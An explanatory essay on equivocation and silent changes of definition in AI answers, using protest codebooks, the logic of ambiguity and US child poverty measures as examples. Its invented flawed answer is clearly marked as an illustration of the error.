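# Equivocation and Silent Changes of Definition in AI Answers

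## What counts as a silent change of definition

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses in reasoning that needs a single sense. Philosophers have studied it as a source of bad arguments since Aristotle. (In everyday English the word can also mean evasiveness, but this section does not use it that way.) AI systems can equivocate too. They can also make a silent change of definition, a slightly broader fault in which the system starts applying a new definition of a word partway through an answer, or from one answer to the next, without telling the reader. This can mislead even when no argument depends on the change. It matters most with contested terms, such as "poverty", "racism" and "protest". These have several defensible definitions that classify some real cases differently, so the choice of definition can decide whether a factual claim is true.

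### Four definitions of "protest"

Social scientists who count protests work from codebooks, which are written instructions for which events to record and how to label them. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared four codebooks from real projects. ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) was a programme for extracting events from text by computer. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) tracks political violence and demonstrations worldwide. CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) is the coding scheme behind several machine-coded datasets. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, covers only the United States.

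| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | No | No, three or more | Apparently yes | Yes |
| A crowd that turns violent | Yes | No, a riot | Yes, as a subclass | Yes, unless harming people was the main purpose |
| A labour strike | Yes | Only with a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Only until April 2023 |
| A hunger strike | No mention | No | Yes, as a subclass | No mention |
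| An online gathering | Probably not | No | No mention | Yes |

The wording behind these entries varies as much as the verdicts. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE English Event Guidelines* (2005) require "a large number of people" in a public area, and their examples include a union beginning a strike and a rioting crowd overturning cars. ACLED requires only three people, in person, but a few broken windows move the event from "Protests" to "Riots". CAMEO's protest category appears in Parus Analytics' *14* (the title is the category's number). It includes rioting, but violence against people belongs under another heading.

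Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, coders never use the label "riot", on the grounds that authorities and opponents use the word to discredit protesters. They record a crowd that smashes windows for a political cause as "direct action". Yet the project's own page lists riots among the crowds it collects data on. An answer stating that the project had labelled no riots would therefore be literally true but would mislead readers about the events it recorded.

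Each of these codebooks suits a purpose, and Halterman and Keith don't think any one of them is the accurate one. A political scientist who suspects that large peaceful crowds make others feel safe to speak out has good reason to exclude riots, while someone studying unrest in general would want to include them.

A definition can change silently when an answer draws on two codebooks at once. Suppose a user asks an AI system how peaceful the American protests after the killing of George Floyd were. The system answers that there were nearly 12,000 anti-racism protests, that participants in protests do not engage in violence, and that nearly 12,000 gatherings therefore took place without violence by participants. The count comes from the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Contours of the George Floyd Uprising*, and the claim about participants is part of ACLED's definition of a protest. Each is correct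 under its own source's definition, but the count includes events at which people broke windows or looted. The Crowd Counting Consortium found no reported property damage at more than 96 percent of the events, which leaves several hundred where there was some. The conclusion is false of those events, and a reader could not tell from the wording, because the answer uses the word "protest" in both senses.

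### Senses and definitions

A sense is one of the meanings a word can carry. A word with more than one sense is ambiguous, as "bat" is because it can mean the animal or the club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, context dependence and generality. A vague word has borderline cases. "Bald" has a single meaning, but there is no exact number of hairs at which it stops applying. A context-dependent word keeps its meaning while what it refers to changes with the situation, as "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A general word covers different cases under one meaning, as "aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister.

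One test for whether a word is ambiguous is whether a sentence can apply it and deny it to the same thing without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true of anyone. By that test, the ordinary word "protest" is probably more general than ambiguous, because it leaves open the crowd's size and conduct. The word is also vague, and so is ACE's attempt to define it more precisely, since "a large number of people" has borderline cases too.

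"Protest" functions like an ambiguous word in practice because researchers have deliberately given it extra meanings. A dictionary definition is meant to explain how people generally use a word. Halterman and Keith give an example, adapted from the lexical database WordNet, that defines a protest as a public, often organised, "manifestation of dissent". A stipulative definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "imparts a meaning to the defined term". ACLED's definition is stipulative, and requires three or more people who protest in person and are not violent themselves. That ordinary speakers call a lone man with a placard a protester is therefore not a relevant objection to it.

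A word with only one dictionary entry can still change definition silently, either between two stipulated definitions or between a stipulated definition and the ordinary sense. These changes are harder to notice than a switch between two senses of "bat", because the definitions agree on most of the cases that come to mind. For example, a peaceful march of 5,000 people on a state capitol against a new law counts under all four codebooks. The Crowd Counting Consortium's guidelines use "protest" broadly, as shorthand for everything the project records. Since 2022 they have also used it narrowly, for one event type among several, a crowd gathering against a nearby target or in reaction to a recent event. Rallies, marches and caravans are protests in the broad sense but usually not in the narrow one.

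Readers can also be too quick to accuse an answer of changing its definition. The philosopher Saul Kripke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it lazy to posit an ambiguity whenever a thesis runs into trouble, because anyone facing a counterexample can claim that the key word meant something else. It is just as easy to claim that an answer changed its definition. The accusation is credible when the accuser gives both definitions and a case that fits only one of them.

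### Where a switch can occur

In the George Floyd example, the definition changes within a single inference. The two premises use "protest" in different senses, but the conclusion follows only if they use it in the same sense. The argument is therefore invalid, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

A change between sentences of one answer is harder to notice. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), researchers from the Crowd Counting Consortium reported 4,770 anti-Trump protests in April and May 2025. According to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), roughly 97 percent of US demonstrations in 2025 involved no violence or police intervention. An answer might put these findings in neighbouring sentences, calling both sets of events "protests", without drawing a conclusion. The answer would contain no faulty inference, but a reader may well infer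 that about 143 of the anti-Trump protests, or 3 percent of 4,770, involved violence or police intervention. The figures in the Waging Nonviolence article are far lower, with police injuries at three events and participant injuries or property damage at two.

Definitions are only part of the mismatch, because the 97 percent figure also covers demonstrations on every subject across the year and counts both police intervention and violence as trouble. But the choice of word still matters, because "demonstrations" in the ACLED overview includes violent demonstrations as well as events in the "Protests" category. For "Protests" alone, the share without violence by participants is 100 percent by definition. An answer that replaces "demonstrations" with "protests" to read more smoothly therefore changes what the percentage measures.

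A switch of definition between turns of a conversation, or between separate conversations, differs from a switch within a single argument. Say a user asks on Monday whether a one-day walkout by hospital staff was a protest, and the model answers yes, in line with CAMEO. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the same user asks again and the model answers no, in line with ACLED, because the staff stayed at home and held no demonstration. The two claims contradict each other as worded, but they can both be true once the definitions are written in. No single argument contains both claims, so the reasoning may have been sound each time. Still, the user can't safely repeat either answer without its definition, which the model didn't give.

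A change of definition between turns can also lead to equivocation within an argument. Later in Monday's exchange, the user asks whether the hospital staff broke the law. The model reasons that the walkout was a protest, that the law requires organisers of protests to notify the police, and that the organisers gave no notice. If the statute defines a protest as an assembly in a public place, the model is using its earlier "yes" as a premise in an argument that requires a different sense of "protest".

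### What resembles a silent switch

"She walked along the bank to the bank" uses one word in two senses and does no harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an ambiguous sentence need not leave any doubt about what the speaker meant. Here "walked along" fixes the first sense and "to" suggests the second, so readers can tell that the sense has changed and have no reason to apply a fact about riversides to financial institutions. In a silent switch, readers have every reason to think that both uses refer to the same thing.

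An announced change of definition is harmless because the reader can allow for it. The Crowd Counting Consortium stopped collecting labour strikes on 1 April 2023, partly because a project at Cornell University was already doing it well. The release note gives the date, the reasons, and the records to filter out when comparing totals across years. It also includes a warning that the filter would wrongly remove student climate protests from the late 2010s, which coders had entered as "strikes". Without the note, the same change would look like a fall in protest activity.

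A plain factual error doesn't change the definition. If a coder using ACLED's rule records a gathering of two people as a protest, we can show the mistake by checking the case against that rule, under which the gathering is too small to count. The same check finds no error in a silent switch, because each claim is true under the definition it uses. A single wrong label doesn't always show whether someone has made an error or switched definitions, but several wrong labels that all fit a different definition suggest a switch.

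Halterman and Keith show the practical consequences of this difference with a simulation. They generated artificial events in which peaceful protests raise a political outcome by 1 and violent events lower it by 5. They then estimated the effect of protest using labels from two codebooks, one that excludes violent events and one that doesn't mention violence and so includes them. More accurate labelling by the model narrows the margin of error around the right answer when the codebook is complete, but with the incomplete codebook the estimate stays wrong even as the model's labelling errors approach zero. With their settings, the incomplete codebook gives an expected estimate of about −0.5 when the true effect is +1, so protest appears to lower the outcome. Correcting individual labels can't fix this, because every label is correct by the codebook that produced it.

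A model can also reverse a verdict without changing what its words mean. Suppose it calls a protest peaceful, then withdraws the statement when a user points out that the crowd threw stones. It has changed its mind because of new evidence and still uses "peaceful" in the same sense. If it instead stands by the statement and begins to use "peaceful" for any event without deaths, the statement holds only because the definition has changed. A model may also come to think that its first definition was a poor one, and if it says so, the change is announced rather than silent.

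### Why a model can switch without any sign

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each from the text before it. It keeps no separate list of definitions, but it can use a definition that it or the user wrote earlier in the text. If the text uses the word "protest" without defining it, the sense the model uses depends on its training and the nearby words, so it may differ between a paragraph about trade unions and one about looting.

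When a codebook lacked detail, human coders would ask whether strikes counted as protests, or how many people had to turn up. Halterman and Keith argue that such questions forced researchers to work out what they meant. A model prompted only with "Classify as protest: yes/no" will return plausible labels without asking anything, which they call silent failure. They recommend writing down the full definition and giving it to both the model and the human experts, even when the researcher already has a clear idea of it.

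## How a change of meaning breaks an inference

The study of fallacies, which are arguments that seem better than they are, begins with Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*. Aristotle counted six fallacies that depend on language and seven that don't, such as begging the question. The first of the six is ambiguity, which we now call equivocation. Others exploit a sentence's grammar, the grouping of its words or its accents.

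Aristotle also explained why such arguments fool people. We can't bring the things we discuss into the conversation, so we use names in their place and assume that what follows for the names follows for the things. People who calculate with counters make the same assumption. But there are more things than names, so one name has to cover several things. An expert with counters can easily cheat a beginner, and someone who handles names badly goes wrong in the same way as that beginner.

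One of Aristotle's examples has the form of a syllogism, an argument in which two premises link three terms:

- What needs to be is good.
- Evils need to be.
- Therefore, evils are good.

The middle term, "what needs to be", appears in both premises and is the only link between "evils" and "good". The first premise is plausible if the phrase means "what ought to exist". The second is plausible if it means "what is inevitable", since some evil is always inevitable. When these meanings are substituted, the premises become "what ought to exist is good" and "evils are inevitable". The argument then has four terms instead of three, and nothing connects evils with goodness.

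Logicians call this the fallacy of four terms. The error would be easy to spot if the four terms looked different, but here the repeated phrase makes two of them look like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists equivocation among the informal fallacies, which are easier to expose by examining what the words mean than by writing the argument in symbols. Examining the meanings can also be hard. Aristotle thought that ambiguity deceives us because we fail to distinguish an ambiguous term's meanings, and that some terms, such as "sameness", have meanings that are difficult to distinguish.

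### Validity when a word is ambiguous

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. This assumes that every sentence is true or false. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that an ambiguous sentence is strictly neither, because only its disambiguations are true or false. A disambiguation is a reading that fixes a sense for each occurrence of an ambiguous word. It is mixed if the same word gets different senses at different places, as "bank" does in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", and unmixed if each word keeps one sense throughout.

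In classical logic, the kind that introductory courses teach, a valid form guarantees a true conclusion from true premises only on an unmixed reading, where each ambiguous expression keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. Lewis uses reasoning by elimination ("A or B; not A; therefore B") to show what can happen on a mixed reading.

The one-day hospital walkout is a protest under CAMEO's definition but not under ACLED's, because the staff stayed at home. Someone might argue, for example, that the walkout was either a protest or a fire drill, and that since it was not a protest, it must have been a fire drill.

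| "Protest" in the first premise | "Protest" in the second premise | "It was a protest or a fire drill" | "It was not a protest" | "It was a fire drill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | CAMEO | True | False | False |
| ACLED | ACLED | False | True | False |
| CAMEO | ACLED | True | True | False |
| ACLED | CAMEO | False | False | False |

If "protest" has the same definition in both premises, one premise is false and the argument doesn't support its conclusion about a fire drill. Both premises are true only if the first uses CAMEO's definition and the second uses ACLED's, and even then the conclusion is false. A reader who checked each premise against its own source would find no error in either.

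### Logics that tolerate ambiguity

One response is to weaken logic until it no longer permits such steps. Lewis calls a sentence "true-osd" if it is true on some disambiguation, and "false-osd" if it is false on some disambiguation. A sentence can be true on all its readings, false on all of them, or, like "The walkout was a protest", true on some and false on others.

The usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" carry over to truth-osd, as long as mixed readings count. "Not A" is true-osd exactly when A is false-osd, and "A and B" is true-osd exactly when both A and B are true-osd. So "The walkout was a protest and it was not a protest" is true-osd, because it is true when "protest" has CAMEO's definition in the first half and ACLED's in the second.

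The philosopher Graham Priest had already built a logic that works this way. He named it LP, for "logic of paradox", and meant it for sentences that seem to be literally both true and false, such as "This sentence is false". Lewis thought nothing could be literally both, and declined to argue the point. But he noticed that Priest's rules suit ambiguous sentences, which can be true on one reading and false on another.

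In LP, an argument is valid if, whenever all the premises are true on at least one reading (true-osd), the conclusion is too. A stricter logic, R-mingle, also requires that whenever the premises are true on all their readings, the conclusion is true on all of its own. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a standard that lets a word change its sense between sentences but not within one. An argument meets it if, whenever each premise is true on some unmixed reading of its own, meaning one that keeps each word to a single sense, the conclusion is also true on some unmixed reading.

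| Step | Classical logic | LP | R-mingle | Jaśkowski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "A and B", infer "A" | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| From "A", infer "A or B" | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| From "A" and "B", infer "A and B" | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| From "A or B" and "not A", infer "B" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| From "A and not A", infer "B" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
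| From "A", infer "B or not B" | Valid | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

Reasoning by elimination fails on every standard except the classical one. The step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" also fails when "if A then B" means only "not A or B", because the step is then a form of elimination. Using another standard therefore means giving up a lot. For example, a doctor who rules out one of two possible diagnoses could no longer conclude by logic alone that the patient has the other, even when neither diagnosis is ambiguous.

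Classical logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from a contradiction because a contradiction is never true. LP and R-mingle block this inference because a contradiction can be true on a mixed reading, where a word changes sense within the sentence. Jaśkowski's standard allows the inference because "protest" must keep one sense within a sentence, which makes the contradiction false.

For the same reason, under Jaśkowski's standard, we can't join two premises with "and". "The walkout was a protest" and "The walkout was not a protest" are each true on some reading, but the combined sentence isn't true on any unmixed reading. Lewis describes his own inconsistent beliefs in a similar way. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs in different situations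 and never on all three at once, so he says he didn't believe the three together.

R-mingle and LP treat "B or not B" differently. "The walkout was a protest or it was not a protest" is false if "protest" has ACLED's sense in the first half and CAMEO's in the second, so in R-mingle it does not follow from a premise that is true on every reading. The step is valid in LP, but LP loses contraposition, the rule that if A implies C, then "not C" implies "not A". Lewis considers that a large loss in exchange for a simpler definition of validity.

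### Who needs a logic for ambiguity?

Lewis says that pessimists need a logic for ambiguity. Teachers of logic tell students to remove all ambiguity before applying logic, and the pessimist replies that nobody can do this. Ambiguity in a broad sense includes vagueness and unsettled meaning, which affect the whole language, so there is no unambiguous language in which to clear it up. Pessimists can accept each premise only as true on some reading, and they can't tell whether any unmixed reading makes all the premises true together, so the guarantee that classical logic offers is useless to them. Lewis writes that Jaśkowski's logic offers a better one, but that pessimists will still call it useless because they can't tell whether the reading that makes a premise true is mixed.

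Lewis grants that full disambiguation may be impossible but thinks it is more than we need. For arguments built with "and", "or" and "not", it is enough that each sentence is true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. For example, a large peaceful march on a state capitol is a protest under all four codebooks, so an argument about it can safely leave "protest" ambiguous, but an argument about the walkout can't. Lewis believes we can often meet this standard and has no firm view on whether we always can.

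The pessimist's case looks weak for many contested terms, because the sources behind the claims have published their definitions, and the writer of an answer can look them up and choose one. A reader who sees only the finished answer may still be in the pessimist's position, since each premise seems true in some sense and the reader can't tell from the text which sense is meant.

### A fault in the reasons

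Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, denies that equivocation is a logical fault. He compares two arguments. A biology teacher tells a class that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. Someone else argues that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. Only the second argument equivocates, yet both have the same form, and both are valid if "bats" has one sense throughout. A pupil could misread the teacher's argument so that it became invalid, but that wouldn't be the teacher's fault.

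Stoneham rejects the explanation that the argument about handles equivocates because no single sense of "bats" makes both its premises true. If the teacher had said that bats swim, no single sense would have made both premises true either, but that would have been an ordinary mistake about bats. Requiring that the premises could not be true together doesn't help, since the flying mammals could have had handles.

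Stoneham thinks the difference lies in the speaker's reasons. The person who argues about handles has a reason to assert the first premise if "bats" means the animals, and a reason to assert the second if it means the clubs, but neither sense gives a reason to assert both. The argument is valid, but the person can't persuade anyone of all its premises.

Stoneham's harder example, which he adapted from the philosopher Nigel Warburton, runs as follows:

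- Equality between all people is impossible because of unavoidable individual differences.
- Socialism presupposes equality between all people.
- Therefore, socialism is mistaken.

"Equality" could mean uniform outcomes or equal treatment. Neither premise is obviously false in either sense, so we can't tell just by reading the argument whether it equivocates. We have to ask for the arguer's reasons. An arguer equivocates if they support the first premise by pointing to differences in talent, which make uniform outcomes impossible, and the second by quoting socialists who demand equal treatment. Another arguer might use the same words but believe that socialists demand uniform outcomes, and offer evidence for it. On Stoneham's account, this arguer doesn't equivocate, however poor the evidence.

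This account explains why a charge of equivocation is often hard to settle from the wording alone. To rebut the charge, the accused has to give reasons for both premises with the term used in the same sense. The account also has the awkward consequence, which Stoneham accepts, that someone who doesn't intend a single sense argues invalidly but does not equivocate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires only that an argument exploit a term whose meaning changes between occurrences. This disagreement matters less for an AI answer than it might seem. It is hard to establish what a language model intends, but a reader can check whether the reasons in the text support every premise in one sense. If they don't, the conclusion lacks support on either account.

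### One argument or several

The philosopher Douglas Walton describes an equivocal argument as several defective arguments that look like one good one. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) applies his description to an example from the logician C. L. Hamblin: all acts prescribed by law are obligatory, and failing to perform an obligatory act deserves disapproval, so failing to perform an act prescribed by law deserves disapproval.

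"Obligatory" can mean legally or morally obligatory. If it has the legal sense in both premises, the conclusion follows, but the second premise is then the doubtful claim that every failure to do what is legally obligatory deserves disapproval. If it has the moral sense in both, the conclusion also follows, but the first premise is then the doubtful claim that every act prescribed by law is morally obligatory. If it has the legal sense in the first premise and the moral sense in the second, both premises are acceptable, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

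Walton's description keeps what is right in both of the other views. The reading that uses the word in two senses fails in the way Lewis's counterexample shows, because its premises can be true and its conclusion false. The readings that keep to one sense fail in the way Stoneham describes, because the arguer has given no good reason for one of the premises. If we treat these readings as separate arguments, we don't have to decide whether equivocation is really a fault in the logic or in the reasons.

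The same paper explains why Hamblin's example is more likely to fool someone than an argument about river banks and financial banks. "Waiting for a red traffic light is obligatory, just as helping someone in need" sounds natural because "obligatory" also has a general sense that covers both law and morality. "Bank" has no general sense that covers both riversides and financial institutions, so saying that a biologist and a central banker both work "on a bank" immediately sounds wrong. A change of meaning is therefore easier to miss when the senses are closely related, as rival definitions of a contested term usually are.

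### A single claim

These accounts differ when there is only one claim and no inference. Suppose an answer has adopted ACLED's definition of "protest" but calls the hospital walkout a protest only because CAMEO's definition includes strikes. Stoneham counts this as equivocation, because the reason supports the claim only in a sense other than the one adopted. His account doesn't require an inference or a second use of the word.

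Lewis's logics classify the sentence as true on one reading and false on another, but they can't test it for validity, because validity is a property of arguments. Walton's description doesn't apply either, because a lone assertion contains no arguments to separate. *The Fallacy of Equivocation* (Mac, 1993) sets five conditions for rejecting an argument as equivocal, and a lone assertion doesn't meet the first, which is that someone has drawn a conclusion from one or more premises.

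The disagreement shrinks once the answer gives its reason. "CAMEO includes strikes among protests, so the walkout was a protest" is a short argument, and it is faulty on all of these accounts if "protest" in the conclusion has ACLED's sense. It therefore makes sense to treat the reasons a written answer offers for a claim as part of its reasoning, even when it doesn't set them out as premises. If the answer offers no reason, a reader can show at most that the claim is ambiguous, or that an earlier claim used a different definition. The second case would be a silent switch without an equivocation.

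### Substitution and bridge premises

Walton's way of separating the arguments is also a practical check, the substitution test. In each claim, we replace the key word with the definition under which there is reason to believe that claim, then see whether the conclusion still follows. This definition may differ from the one the writer gave at the start.

The earlier argument was that the hospital walkout was a protest and that its organisers broke the law by not notifying the police. The claim that it was a protest relies on CAMEO's definition, but we will assume the law defines a protest as an assembly in a public place. If we replace "protest" with what it means in each premise, the premises are that the walkout was a strike, that organisers of assemblies in public places must notify the police, and that these organisers didn't. It no longer follows that anyone broke the law.

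The argument also needs the claim that the walkout was an assembly in a public place. This is a bridge premise, an added claim that allows a step from one sense of a word to another. Here it is false because the staff stayed at home. If they had picketed the hospital entrance on a public street, it would have been true and the conclusion would have followed. A change of sense therefore leaves a gap in the argument, which a true bridge premise can sometimes fill.

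Aristotle saw the need for something similar. In his example, someone who has proved a point about a "doublet" should state the conclusion about a "doublet" and not a "cloak", even if the words mean the same thing. The conclusion about a cloak would be true, but a further question would be needed to show that the words share a meaning. An equivocator changes the meaning instead of the word, but also leaves out a premise about how words and meanings match.

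Some bridge premises hold only in one direction. For example, every protest in the Crowd Counting Consortium's narrow sense is also a protest in its broad sense. So a fact about all protests in the broad sense also holds for those in the narrow sense, but a fact about all protests in the narrow sense may be false of rallies and marches, which are protests only in the broad sense. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* uses the term "meaning postulate" for a link that holds because of what the words mean. In the paper's example, anything that is a duck in a specific sense is also a duck in the general sense, and an opponent can't avoid this conclusion by distinguishing the two senses.

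In Hamblin's example, an arguer accused of equivocation could also reply that "obligatory" meant "legally or morally obligatory" all along. That removes the ambiguity, but the arguer must then defend the claim that failing to meet either kind of obligation deserves disapproval. An extreme legal positivist could instead reply that legal and moral obligation are the same thing, which is a very controversial bridge premise. With disputed social terms, the bridge premise is often what the two sides disagree about.

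The substituted definitions contain ambiguous words of their own, so the test has to stop somewhere. The same paper discusses the claim that Columbus's ship the *Santa Maria* was fast. She was slow compared with a modern sailboat. She could sail fast for a fifteenth-century ship, but in practice she sailed slowly because her companion ships were much smaller. The paper calls a statement precise enough for a conversation if all its relevant readings are acceptable, or all are unacceptable. This standard is close to Lewis's, and it suggests that a further distinction is worth drawing only if it could change whether a premise is acceptable.

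Substitution also requires someone who knows both definitions. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) imagines Suzy, who grew up partly in Australia and partly in the United States and doesn't know exactly how many a billion is. She reads in an Australian newspaper that the US national debt is $13 billion. The newspaper uses the older "long scale", on which a billion is a million million. In America, where a billion is a thousand million, she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. She concludes that Gates could pay off the debt. Both premises are true, but the debt is about 245 times his fortune. Writing out the numbers would expose the mistake, but Suzy can't do that because she relies on the people around her for the meaning of "billion" and doesn't realise that they disagree.

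### Shifts that a thinker can't notice

Philosophers of mind have debated a stranger version of Suzy's mistake since the 1980s. Content externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Tyler Burge, an externalist, imagined a person secretly moved to a planet where people call a different liquid "water". Eventually, the traveller's new "water" thoughts are about the new liquid. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, argues that memories of Earth would still be about the old one. The traveller could then combine "There was water in that lake" with "There is water in this lake", infer that there is water in both, and equivocate without being able to notice it by introspection. Boghossian counts this against externalism, because the traveller seems to lack only a fact about the world but turns out to have made an error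 in logic. Burge replied that memory preserves a concept throughout a piece of reasoning, so the traveller doesn't equivocate. Robert Stalnaker discussed a man who takes the bow of one ship and the stern of another for a single vessel, and proposed that the man tacitly assumes a false premise, "this ship is that one", which would be a bridge premise in thought. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian objects that the traveller couldn't deliberately think that the two liquids are the same, since he doesn't know that he has two concepts. Philosophers also disagree about how often such shifts happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), Peter Ludlow thinks they are common, because people move between groups that use words such as "chicory" or "pragmatism" differently. Gerken (2009), in *Conceptual Equivocation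 and Epistemic Relevance*, argues that Ludlow's example doesn't support so general a claim, but suggests that the risk is extraordinarily high in philosophy.

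## How mixed definitions produce false claims on disputed questions

The US Census Bureau publishes two child poverty rates every year. Between 2021 and 2022, one barely moved and the other more than doubled. An answer that takes its 2021 figure from one measure and its 2022 figure from the other can report a trend that neither measure supports.

### Two ways to count poor children

Under both measures, the Bureau counts everyone in a family as poor if the family's resources fall below a threshold. *Poverty in the United States* (Shrider and Creamer, 2023) lists the differences. The official measure, which dates from the 1960s, defines resources as cash income before tax. Its threshold is three times the cost of a minimum food diet in 1963, adjusted each year for consumer prices, and is the same everywhere in the country.

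The Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), first released in 2011, defines resources more broadly. The Bureau adds tax credits and benefits such as food aid and housing subsidies, then subtracts taxes, medical costs and work expenses. The threshold depends on families' recent spending on food, clothing, housing, utilities, telephone and internet, and it is higher where housing costs more. The SPM also counts unmarried partners and foster children as family.

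For a family of two adults and two children in 2025, the official poverty threshold was $32,649, while the SPM threshold for renters was $41,701, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026). If one such family rented in a place with average housing costs, earned $38,000, and had $40,000 after all the SPM's additions and subtractions, it would be poor under the SPM only. If a second family renting in the same place earned $31,000 but had $43,000 after larger credits and benefits, it would be poor under the official measure only. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) puts 16.7 million people in the first family's position and 6.9 million in the second's.

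The national rates for children were as follows.

| Share of children in poverty | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official measure | 15.3% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| SPM | 5.2% | 12.4% | 13.4% |

Pandemic aid did much to lower the SPM figure for 2021. Congress raised the Child Tax Credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and made it payable in full to parents who owed no income tax. The Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022) estimates that the credit kept 2.9 million children above the SPM line that year, 2.1 million of them because of the expansion. The expansion and the stimulus payments then expired, and the SPM rate rose steeply. The official rate did not directly reflect these changes because it is based on cash income before tax, which excludes tax credits.

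The Bureau first published these SPM figures for 2021 and 2022 before the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected errors in the 2019 to 2024 thresholds in July 2026. According to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), the correction lowered SPM rates for the whole population by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in the years up to 2023 and did not meaningfully change the trend.

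### A trend that neither measure shows

Suppose a user asks an AI system what happened to child poverty when the expanded credit ended. The following answer is invented:

> In 2021, 15.3 percent of American children lived in poverty. In 2022 the figure was 12.4 percent. Child poverty therefore fell by almost a fifth after the expanded Child Tax Credit ended, which suggests that the credit had done little to reduce it.

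Both figures are genuine Census Bureau child poverty rates for the years given. But the first is an official rate and the second is an SPM rate. With two measures and two years, a writer can pair the figures in four ways:

| 2021 figure | 2022 figure | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 15.3% | Official, 15.0% | −0.3 | −2% |
| SPM, 5.2% | SPM, 12.4% | +7.2 | +138% |
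| Official, 15.3% | SPM, 12.4% | −2.9 | −19% |
| SPM, 5.2% | Official, 15.0% | +9.8 | +188% |

Only the first two rows show a change in child poverty. The invented answer uses the third row, and the fall it reports, almost a fifth, is wrong under either measure. With different sources, the answer could have used the fourth row and claimed that child poverty had nearly tripled.

Splitting the false result into two parts shows where it comes from:

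12.4 − 15.3 = (12.4 − 5.2) + (5.2 − 15.3) = 7.2 − 10.1 = −2.9

The 7.2 points are the real rise under the SPM. The 10.1 points are the gap between the two measures in 2021, not a change over time. Because the gap is larger than the rise and has the opposite sign, the answer reports a steep increase as a fall. The substitution test from the previous section would expose the mistake, since subtracting "children in families with low cash income" from "children in families with low resources after taxes and benefits" clearly doesn't give a trend.

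The 2025 figures would make such a mistake harder to spot. Both measures give 13.4 percent for that year, although they don't count all the same children as poor. A reader who checks the 2025 figure will find it correct under either measure, but child poverty has fallen by 1.9 percentage points since 2021 if the 2021 figure comes from the official measure and risen by 8.2 points if it comes from the SPM.

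A comparison can be unsound even when it labels both measures. First Focus, a children's advocacy group, stated in *Decline proves "child poverty is a policy decision"* that government assistance had delivered a child poverty rate of 5.2 percent in 2021 under the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM), and that without this assistance the official rate "climbs to 15.3%". The group named both measures, so it made no silent switch. But the comparison works only if the official rate is what the SPM rate would be without government aid, and it isn't. The official measure already counts government cash assistance as income, and the two measures have different thresholds and rules about who belongs to a family.

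A sounder method is to use the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) for both rates and leave one programme out of the second. The Census Bureau's breakdown of children by income implies that the SPM child poverty rate in 2021 would have been about 9.1 percent without the Child Tax Credit, assuming families behaved the same way. The rate with the credit was 5.2 percent, so the credit's effect was about 3.9 points. This figure doesn't measure the effect of all government aid, but the two rates differ only in whether the credit is counted.

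### When two claims really contradict each other

In September 2026 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research organisation, noted that child poverty had reached a record low in 2025 under the official measure, in an entry titled *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021*. For 2025, "child poverty is at a record low" is true under the official measure, and "child poverty is more than twice its record low" is true under the Supplemental Poverty Measure. Someone who read these claims in different places, without the measures named, might conclude that one of the writers was wrong.

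Two claims about a rate contradict each other only if they use the same definition and cover the same population and period. If any of these differ, both claims can be true.

Definitions have to match in detail, down to the version of a measure. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* compares two versions of the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) for people of all ages in 2025. Under the standard version, poverty was 13.1 percent, statistically unchanged from 13.0 percent the year before. Under the "anchored" version, it fell from 13.0 to 12.6 percent. The anchored poverty threshold rises only with prices, while the standard one also rises when families' inflation-adjusted spending on basic needs has grown. "SPM poverty fell in 2025" is therefore true under the anchored version and false under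 the standard one, so a writer who names only "the SPM" hasn't given readers enough information to tell whether the claim is true.

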